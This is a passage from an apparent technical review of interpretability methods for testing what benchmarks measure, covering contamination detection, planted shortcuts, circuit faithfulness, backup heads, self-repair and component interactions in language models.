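*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains why such detectors can mislead. A classifier trained to separate two sets of items will use any difference between them, including topic, style and date. If it uses activations recorded after the model has seen the answer, it may also detect whether the model can solve the item. Contamination raises accuracy, so the classifier would then give the same information as the score it was supposed to explain. The same concern applies to Yan and colleagues' layer-by-layer classifiers,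 because the original model solved the "stable" items and was supposed to have failed the "leaked" ones.

Braun designed a stricter test that reads activations before the answer and corrects for surface differences between the sets. The test detected no contamination in any model, including some that their makers had deliberately contaminated. One result had looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. The test may be too weak to detect a few exposures.

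Even a perfect detector would not show whether a stored answer affects the score. Braun cites Magar and Schwartz, who distinguish memorisation, in which a model has stored an item, from exploitation, in which the stored item changes its answer. A model might be able to recite the inequality problem and its answer, 4, but still do the algebra when asked to solve it. Its score on that item would then fairly measure its algebra, despite the leak.

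Only an intervention can test for exploitation directly, by removing the stored answer and checking whether the model still gets the item right. It is difficult to do this without damaging the relevant ability. The curvature edit that suppressed recitation in OLMo-2, for example, also lowered its arithmetic scores. Researchers also need to know which answers the model has stored. They usually have to guess for public models, but when they train a model on deliberately wrong labels, they know exactly what it had to memorise.

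## Models with planted shortcuts and known mechanisms

When disabling a component changes nothing, either the model does not depend on it or the experiment has missed the dependence. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such a case in models that read chest X-rays. In 62% of clinical images, one attention head put about a third of its attention on annotations instead of the patient's body. Disabling that head in two diagnostic classifiers made no measurable difference to how they handled annotated images. The paper treats this as a failure of ablation, but the null result could also be right. A head can attend to an annotation without affecting the diagnosis, and nobody knows whether these diagnoses depend on the annotations.

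Researchers can train a model to use a particular shortcut, memorise particular items or compute with particular components, and then check whether interventions find what they planted. They can count how often a method is right only in models like these, where the correct answer is known in advance.

### Gender as a shortcut for profession

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

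The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features in the activations that affected the classifier's answers. They inspected the text that activated each feature and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They then set those 55 to zero. This method required no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. In the table, agreement with gender is the share of answers that would be right if the labels stood for gender, so 50% means no relationship. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy. The retrained classifiers learned from the same biased data, but without the ablated features.

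| Model | Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| | Features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| | Ablated and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| | Features ablated | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% |
| | Ablated and retrained | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
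| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| | Features ablated | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% |
| | Ablated and retrained | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% |

Ablation removed nearly all dependence on gender in every model, so it correctly identified the shortcut. In the Gemma models, however, accuracy on profession hardly improved until the researchers retrained the classifier. The activations already contained enough information about profession, but the original classifier used it poorly. A low score after ablating a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the intended ability.

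A benchmark with an undiscovered shortcut contains few or no items like the male nurses. The published figures show what ablation would have done to the score on such a benchmark. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second group, every wrong profession matches the person's gender, so:

correct profession = (a + b) / 2

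agreement with gender = (a + 1 − b) / 2

For the original Pythia classifier, this gives an accuracy of 99.3% when gender and profession point to the same answer (a) and 24.5% when they conflict (b), so the classifier followed gender in about three quarters of the conflicting cases. After ablation, a is 92.5% and b is 84.5%. On a benchmark of male professors and female nurses, the score would have fallen by only 7 points, because the remaining features, which relate to profession, give the same answers on those items as gender does.

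If Yin and colleagues measured agreement with gender in the same way, the score for Gemma-2-2B would have fallen by about 25 points, from 99.1% to 74.4%. Yet its original classifier followed gender in 60% of the conflicting cases, less often than Pythia's did. The size of a drop on biased items is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relied on the shortcut.

### Actor names in film reviews

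Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a much rarer cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. When about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy fell by about 30 points on reviews containing the name associated with the opposite sentiment. When 1% contained one, the model misclassified every such review.

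The researchers used path patching to find the responsible components. Path patching is a form of activation patching that also controls which later components receive the replaced activation. The effect ran mainly through the first MLP layer and a few late attention heads. These heads attend to the name and shift the model's prediction towards a label.

They tested whether these components were sufficient to produce the effect by running the model on reviews with a random name and replacing the components' activations with those from the same reviews with the negative actor's name. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points on positive reviews, compared with 19.5 when the name itself was present, and rose by 11.4 points on negative reviews, compared with 16.6. These components therefore account for more than half, but not all, of the effect.

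Disabling the late heads gave the results below, which are averages over positive and negative reviews calculated from the published accuracies.

| Names in the reviews | Intact model | Heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Planted names that match the label | 93.2% | 82.1% |
| Original names | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Planted names that contradict the label | 47.3% | 71.6% |

The first row is for a benchmark that contains the shortcut. The intact model scores 93.2% on it, 15.7 points more than with ordinary names. Disabling the heads removes 11.1 of those points, about 70% of the inflation. The score with ordinary names hardly changes, so general damage can't explain the drop. In this case, the drop in the benchmark score reveals the shortcut but understates its contribution.

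The remaining effect comes almost entirely from one actor's name, which was planted in positive reviews and still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points. The other name lowers accuracy on positive reviews by only 0.8 points. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

### Wrong answers in reasoning tasks

Memorised answers are harder than names to separate from the intended computation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two reasoning tasks and gave 5% of the training items wrong answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers. Each digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so the model could not get the wrong answer by adding.

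The other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer, a model has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. For the mislabelled questions, the training data named someone else. By the end of training, the models reproduced almost all the wrong answers they had been trained on but still answered new questions correctly.

The models learned to reason before they learned to memorise. Early in training, the addition model gave the correct sum even for mislabelled items. The finished model still computed part of the correct sum. When the researchers decoded a prediction from its activations one layer before the end, the first digit matched the true sum about half the time and the memorised answer about 10% of the time. The last layer then replaced the true digit with the memorised one.

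To test whether recall depended on the reasoning, they removed the information about the intermediate person, Drew, from the activations. This substantially harmed recall of the wrong answers, even though a model could in principle link the question directly to its stored answer without Drew. It harmed correct reasoning more.

For addition, the researchers patched activations between versions of the same model from before and after it memorised the wrong labels. In one example, the training label for 3536 + 4028 was 6108 instead of 7564. In the earlier version, one neuron was active for results between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, much like the range rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. The neuron kept this pattern in the later version, except that its activation on this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The model had memorised the wrong answer partly by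 adding an exception to an existing rule.

Copying the earlier activations of a whole layer of MLP neurons into the finished model sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers and barely affected other sums. The effect was greatest in the higher layers. An intervention can remove memorised answers and leave the calculation intact, as the curvature edit did with wrong labels in an image classifier. However, disabling the calculation also disrupts the memorised answers, because they build on it.

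This is a problem for the simplest test of a mathematics benchmark, disabling the arithmetic components and checking whether the score falls, because in these models the score would fall on both calculated and memorised items. Memorised answers also depended on more of the input. Disabling the heads that read the leading digits harmed correct addition far more than recall. Disabling the heads that read the second digits harmed recall about as much as disabling the leading-digit heads did, but harmed correct addition only mildly. A researcher would therefore need both calculated and memorised items to know how large a drop to expect.

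It is unclear how far this applies to leaked benchmark answers. To output a wrong label, the model has to override the result of its own calculation. A leaked answer is normally correct, so a model that can already solve the item is unlikely to store it as an exception. Du and colleagues also used models with only four or eight layers and no earlier training, and larger models might store leaked answers separately.

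### Testing the methods on known circuits

Researchers can also build models whose circuits they know, such as the 86 small transformers in InterpBench. Yin and colleagues ran three circuit-search methods on its main synthetic cases and one realistic language task. The circuits these methods found differed from the true ones by about three connections on average, and 72% to 81% of the errors were missed connections. Ablating the found circuit would leave the missed connections working, so a benchmark would appear to depend less on the mechanism than it does.

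Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared a wider range of methods. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers four tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and ARC, the set of school science questions. They define faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

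Each term is a logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the whole model. The researchers measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of all connections, and calculated the area between the resulting curve and 1, where a smaller area is better.

For one model with a known circuit, they also measured how well each method ranked the connections. The ranking score is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so a random ranking is expected to score 0.5. The table shows selected results. The ARC figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

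| Method | Ranking score, known circuit | Distance, ARC-Easy | Distance, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | | |
| Approximating those patches with one gradient | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Averaging gradients over several steps | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Approximating patches of whole components | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

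Patching each connection separately measures its exact effect, yet this method ranked the connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several together. The result comes from one artificial model, and the same method was among the best on GPT-2. Still, it shows that exact measurements of single connections can lead researchers to the wrong circuit.

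Averaging gradients over several steps had the highest ranking score on the known circuit, but on ARC its circuits were much less faithful than those from the simpler approximation. Circuits built from whole components did little better on ARC than randomly chosen ones in this model, although they were clearly better than random in Gemma-2-2B. Part of their disadvantage comes from the scoring, which counts all of a component's outgoing connections towards the size of the circuit. Still, most of the benchmark studies described so far disable whole heads, neurons or layers.

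The benchmark also tests whether a method can find a particular quantity inside a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. For example, a researcher gives the model 17 + 25 and replaces the supposed carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0. If the replacement changes only the carry, the answer should become 32 instead of 42. Replacing the best match for the carry produced the expected answer in at most 66% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B. The position of the right answer in ARC-Easy questions was easier to find, with success rates of up to 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma. The lower figures for addition may mean that the search failed, or that these models do not carry digits as people do.

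Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons in these tests, though they had done much better in the gender experiment. There, ablating features raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%, while ablating the 55 neurons with the most effect on gender raised it only to 75.5%. In that experiment people read the features and picked out the irrelevant ones, whereas in *MIB* an algorithm made the selection. The advantage of features may therefore depend on whether people can recognise the shortcut.

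### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit for ARC, so researchers have to judge circuits by their faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. It compared pairs of circuits with the same number of connections or heads. The better circuit in a pair was the one that more often gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the whole model. The paper counted a misranking when the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score.

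They first generated the circuits without a search method, by swapping parts of known circuits for components outside them. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on four tasks in ordinary language models. The rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. On a year-completion task, it rose from 4.4% with resample ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation, and in those misranked pairs the circuit ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other.

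The authors then compared circuits that four automatic search methods had produced. In ordinary models, the misranking rates for the individual methods ranged from 13.2% to 24.4% with resample ablation. These are the rates for all four methods together:

| Ablation outside the circuit | Ordinary language models | InterpBench models |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 12.0% |
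| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank half the pairs, or somewhat fewer because the totals include ties, so with zero ablation faithfulness was not much better than chance in ordinary models. Many mistakes were small, though. With resample ablation, the preferred circuit was on average only 0.9 to 2.0 points worse, depending on the search method. The rates are for these particular sets of circuits and could differ for others.

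The proposed explanation is that ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit may score well because it tolerates unusual inputs. To test this, the authors took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, trying up to 50 restorations per pair. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. This shows that the surrounding activations can determine which circuit looks better. It does not show that restoring activations improves rankings in general, because the test included only misranked pairs and allowed many attempts on each.

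A circuit can also reproduce the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Suppose one candidate circuit carries out the intended computation, another carries out a shortcut, and both give the right answers on the benchmark items. Faithfulness and agreement with the model on similar items then can't show which one the model uses. Distinguishing them requires items on which the two would give different answers, like the biographies of male nurses.

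### From planted cases to ordinary benchmarks

Planting a shortcut may make it unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit appeared about equally often. Interpretability tools still revealed the habit much more easily with some training methods than with others. Habits that the researchers blended into a model's original training data were often harder to find than those they added afterwards, as the film review experiment did with its shortcut.

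But planting a known rule can also make the tools look worse. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. A separate language model, the predictor, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the trained models gave no explanations, the predictor was right 75.0% of the time without any tool. The best tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affects the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

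Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method because the original training had damaged their general abilities. One of the tools, which reads intermediate activations as words, improved most in the models that regained the most ability, so damage to the models may explain part of its poor result in *Pando*. These three studies mostly test tools for discovering a hidden behaviour, so they bear only indirectly on ablation and patching. They do show that a tool's success rate on planted cases depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

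Wang and colleagues also planted shortcuts in a setting closer to real benchmarks. They used questions from four medical tests to train models to favour rheumatoid arthritis as the diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. Matched questions without the relevant detail show whether an answer depends on it. A separate AI system that searched for the planted bias did better on models that had kept more of their original abilities.

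Some evidence suggests that interventions can also find shortcuts that nobody planted. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that open-weight models sometimes name a bird when asked for an animal that cannot fly. Disabling certain attention modules largely restored the preference for correct answers, so the models had been able to process the negation, but another mechanism had outweighed it. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a distracting cue lowered a Qwen model's confidence on physics problems. Disabling a few attention heads removed this effect and even overcorrected it, while random changes of equal size had almost no effect. Accuracy on other problems changed only slightly, from 70.0% to 71.3%.

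In both cases, the researchers already suspected a particular cue and could write prompts with and without it. Researchers had the same advantage in the planted experiments. For an ordinary benchmark, someone has to guess the shortcut before writing a pair of prompts to patch between, and success on planted cases is not evidence of how often such guesses are right.

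## When a capability is spread over many components

In the film review experiment, a planted shortcut ran mostly through a few components, so disabling some of them changed the score. The abilities that benchmarks test may depend on many more components, in four ways:

- Redundancy: two or more components can each do the same job.
- Many small contributions: each component adds a little to the right answer, and none matters much alone.
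- Interaction: a component's effect depends on what other components are doing.
- Sharing: the same components serve several abilities.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes some of these arrangements as logic gates. An OR gate needs at least one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Redundancy and small contributions can make the effect of an ablation misleadingly small, sharing can make it misleadingly large, and interaction can do either.

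### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a four-option benchmark, and either of two components, A and B, can supply the calculation that the questions require. Disabling either component alone leaves the score at 0.80, but disabling both lowers it to 0.25, the level of guessing. A researcher who disables one component at a time will see no change in the score and may wrongly conclude that the benchmark doesn't test the calculation, even though the model's whole advantage over guessing depends on it.

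Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar pattern in ten small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Each had 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. Ye selected components that had large gradients but little effect when disabled alone. Disabling them one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while disabling them together lowered it by 43.8. In the most extreme model, disabling them one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, but disabling them together cut it from 73% to zero.

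Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure is relative to the average loss from removing one component, not the sum of the losses. If Ye removed two components from each model, as in the paper's other tests, the sum would be about 6 points and the joint loss about seven times as large. Ye selected the components partly because their individual losses were small, so those small losses are unsurprising. The joint loss does not follow from the selection, and it varied from 10 to 73 points between models that differed only in their random starting values.

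### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A redundant component can contribute little until another fails. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an example in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes sentences about two people. In one sentence, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to name the recipient. The model gives the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's in 99.3% of such sentences.

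Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that one name appears twice, S-inhibition heads steer attention away from that name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the name mover heads, several heads that had contributed little, which they called backup name mover heads, began to copy the name instead.

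McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They distinguish two ways of measuring a component's importance:

- The total effect is the change in the output when researchers replace the component's activation and let all later components respond.
- The direct effect is the change when they replace the activation but hold every other component at its original output.

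Ablating a component measures its total effect. Its direct effect comes from its own term in the running sum, so researchers can estimate it without disabling anything. On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues often found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later components. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

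Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla result counts against this, because DeepMind trained that model without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define:

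self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3, the part of the loss that the rest of the model made up. Measured repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better with the head disabled.

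Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the running sum by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, which shrinks the divisor and enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a remaining logit of 10 grows by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

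Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by 0.3. The ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution.

A backup head causes a more serious problem for anyone testing a benchmark, because the ablation then shows how the damaged model gets its answers, which may differ from how the intact model got them. An unchanged score could mean that the backup carries out the intended computation, so the score still depends on the ability under test, or that the damaged model relies on a surface cue instead, so the benchmark has a shortcut.

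### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to find backup components by removing the main ones first. In GPT-2 small, removing three name movers lowers the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the combined direct effect of eight known backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

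For every other head, the researchers compute:

score = size of the head's effect with the name movers removed − size of its effect with them present

A head scores close to zero if it has little effect in either condition or matters equally in both. A backup head scores high because it starts to matter only once the name movers are removed.

The researchers judged each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ranking heads by single ablation gave an AUC of 0.60, close to the 0.50 expected by chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67, and conditional co-ablation reached 0.94. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40. The method therefore detects a response to the loss of these particular heads, not to damage in general.

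An AUC of 0.94 still allows mistakes near the top of the ranking, since only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups. Average precision, which penalises such mistakes and equals 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.56. But the top eight heads did contribute to the repair. Holding them at their original outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

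The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only about 0.12. The method also requires knowing the main components first. In the invented example with components A and B, a researcher who relied on single ablations would never pick A and so would have nothing to remove before looking for B.

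### Switches or counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a component that stays idle until another one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

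The researchers set these neurons to different doses of their usual signal. A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation from the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. A component that switches on when the signal fails should contribute a constant amount until the dose falls below some threshold. Instead, the contributions of most later components were close to a straight line:

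contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose a component has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −2. It contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, and at −1 it contributes 3. The component would look like a backup switching on, although it follows the same rule at every dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight.

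Of the 81 neurons and other directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

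The evidence favours a gradual response over a switch, but a few doses can't show that the response is exactly linear, and it levelled off beyond −1. The researchers studied only one main task with a one-word answer, and chose candidates that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights could differ elsewhere. As Gong and colleagues removed more name movers, the backups contributed more, which is compatible with a gradual response.

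If many apparent backups are components that normally push against the right answer, a score may survive an ablation because they push against it less afterward, even when the model has no second copy of the ability. Slightly varying an activation in the intact model could reveal such a component before any ablation.

### Repair in models of different sizes

Models that do equally well on a task can differ in how well they compensate for the same damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. All six preferred the right name at least 99% of the time. The researchers then disabled heads that retrieve the name until they had removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The 410-million-parameter model fully offset the loss, but the 12-billion-parameter model's logit difference fell by about 0.38.

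They then removed a somewhat larger contribution and prevented some of the repair by holding other heads at their original outputs. The table shows how much the logit difference fell as a result, with negative values indicating a rise.

| Model size (parameters) | Direct effect removed | Other heads free to respond | Backup heads held | Backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
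| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Most of the small model's repair came from suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to produce. These heads normally reduce the logit difference by 1.1 in the small model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model gains less when they weaken. Its backup heads still help, since holding them fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But while one head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response in the 1-billion-parameter model, it took 34 heads to account for the same share in the largest.

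Both models relied on retrieval in this task, but they differed in how well they compensated for its loss. Someone who disabled retrieval heads in both might therefore wrongly conclude that a benchmark requires retrieval only in the larger model. The result comes from one simple task, although a second family of models showed a similar trend when Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the weights in these heads.

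### Many small contributions

An ability can also survive an ablation without any repair. Suppose 60 components each add 0.05 to a logit difference of 3.0. Removing any six of them leaves 2.7, and the model gives the same answer. If each component adds about the same amount on the other benchmark items, only items where the right answer leads by less than 0.3 can change from right to wrong, so the score may not change. Removing all 60 would reduce the difference to zero, though.

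Searches for important components can miss all 60, since each supplies only 1.7% of the total. Wang and colleagues, for example, identified backup heads using a threshold that required a direct effect of more than 2%.

The logit difference reveals small contributions better than the score does, especially if researchers remove components in steps. In this example, the logit difference falls by 0.3 for every six components removed. With full redundancy, it would stay level until the last capable component is removed, then collapse. The score could follow that pattern in both cases. Bayram's partial ablations of retrieval heads had this kind of late effect in one model.

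Interventions are hard to interpret when a capability may be spread over many components, as a null result in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows. A simple classifier could detect a skill from a few of the numbers in the model's running sum of layer outputs (the residual stream) at an equals sign. Setting up to 256 of the most informative numbers to their averages did not change accuracy on the skill in any of 32 cases. The remaining numbers might carry the skill, the model might pass the information through other tokens, or the classifier might have detected information that the model doesn't use.

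Small contributions can also cancel out. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), disabling a few attention heads in the model SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%. If a researcher disabled those heads along with others that help with arithmetic, the gains and losses could offset each other and make the whole set appear irrelevant.

A null result therefore supports only an upper bound on how much the disabled components contribute. In the example of 60 components, the experiment shows that six of them supply 10% of the logit difference, but it doesn't show that the model could do as well on the benchmark without the ability.

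### Effects that depend on other components

The sixty components in that example always contribute the same amount. In a real model, a component's contribution can depend on the others. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this by patching the same component in both directions:

interaction = loss from corrupting it in the clean run − gain from restoring it in the corrupted run

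Restoring one name mover head in GPT-2 small in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction is 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281, which is negative because the head contributed less when the rest of the model was working normally.

Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Corrupting them in the clean run hurt performance, but restoring them in the corrupted run had almost no effect, because they depend on other heads that were still corrupted. Nine of these heads ranked in the top 26 by corruption, but only one did by restoration. Four backup name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration, but between 15th and 128th by corruption. Either ranking alone therefore understates the role of one group of heads.

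Disabling more heads can do less damage than disabling fewer. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the intact model, but once the circuit is disabled they push the answer towards the wrong name, so replacing their outputs too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. Ablating a large set of components could therefore cause only a small drop even if ablating part of that set would cause a large one.

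More closely matched prompts reduce these interactions. When two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions of patching ranked heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.15. But close matching can also hide relevant heads. For example, patching between two sentences that both contain a repeated name will not reveal the heads that detect repetition.

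### What patching one head at a time can miss

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, illustrate the problem by graphing the outputs of two heads. Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number describes each head's output. Every state of the pair is then a point, with A's output a on the horizontal axis and B's output b on the vertical axis.

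If a researcher patches A, B recalculates its output. With a linear link between the heads, the point moves along a sloping line, b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B, A keeps its original value, a₀, and the point moves straight up or down. Patching one head at a time therefore reaches only the points on two lines. Now consider this term:

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

An interaction term between two heads can be zero whenever only one of them is changed. Adding such a term to a theory of how a model's answer depends on the two heads does not change how well the theory fits any single-head experiment.

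For example, let a₀ and c be 0 and let m be 0.5. The first theory predicts an output of a + b, and the second predicts a + b + a(b − 0.5a). If the researcher patches A to 2, B becomes 1, and both theories predict 3. If the researcher patches B to 2, A stays at 0, and both predict 2. Only patching both heads to 2 distinguishes the theories, because the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 6.

The gap grows with the number of heads, or sites, that a researcher studies. Kadu and colleagues considered all theories that are polynomials of degree three or less, with terms such as a, ab and a²b. With k sites and linear links, such a theory has (k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)/6 coefficients, and patching one site at a time can determine at most 3k + 1 independent combinations of them.

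| Sites | Coefficients | Combinations determined | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These shares describe possible theories, not real models. A model whose heads add their effects has no interaction for single-site patching to miss. The links in real transformers are also not exactly linear, and in 185 test runs on three models, single-site patching always gave some evidence about theories of this form, though much weaker evidence than joint patching gave. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction that the link predicted was more than ten times as large under joint patching.

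Kadu and colleagues then measured an interaction directly in GPT-2 small. They changed the output of an S-inhibition head and checked whether a name mover still had the same effect on the answer. This requires four measurements:

change in B's effect = (both heads patched − only A patched) − (only B patched − neither patched)

When the researchers patched only A, they held B at its original output. The name mover's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, though the median of the largest change in each run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the researchers had set in advance. A planned comparison with control heads was inconclusive because many of the control heads' interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

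This is good evidence against assuming large interactions everywhere, but it covers only part of the circuit. S-inhibition heads normally work by changing what the name movers attend to, and holding a name mover's output fixed blocks that effect. The experiment shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively in the final answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions in the same circuit, possibly because they compared conditions in which the rest of the model also differed.

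When components interact, both a null result and a large drop in benchmark score can be misleading. Disabling a reading component may have no effect on items where the model has another cue but greatly reduce performance on items where it doesn't, so the average effect depends on the mix of items. A component may also look decisive only because an earlier ablation removed the alternative.

### Components that serve many abilities

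Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that detect a repeated name are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns more generally. Disabling them could therefore harm performance on the name task and on other tasks that involve repetition. Similarly, the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied help the model add plain numbers and count months. Disabling shared components like these can lower scores on several benchmarks at once, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects.

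Suppose disabling the components thought to perform arithmetic lowers a model's mathematics score from 80% to 45% and its reading score from 75% to 45%. The components might track who owns what, which both tests require, or disabling them might have damaged the model in general. The drop in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark measures arithmetic. But the drop in reading doesn't show that the components aren't used for arithmetic, since a model can use the same component for both arithmetic and reading. Shared components may also explain why disabling mathematics units lowered theory-of-mind scores more than disabling theory-of-mind units did.

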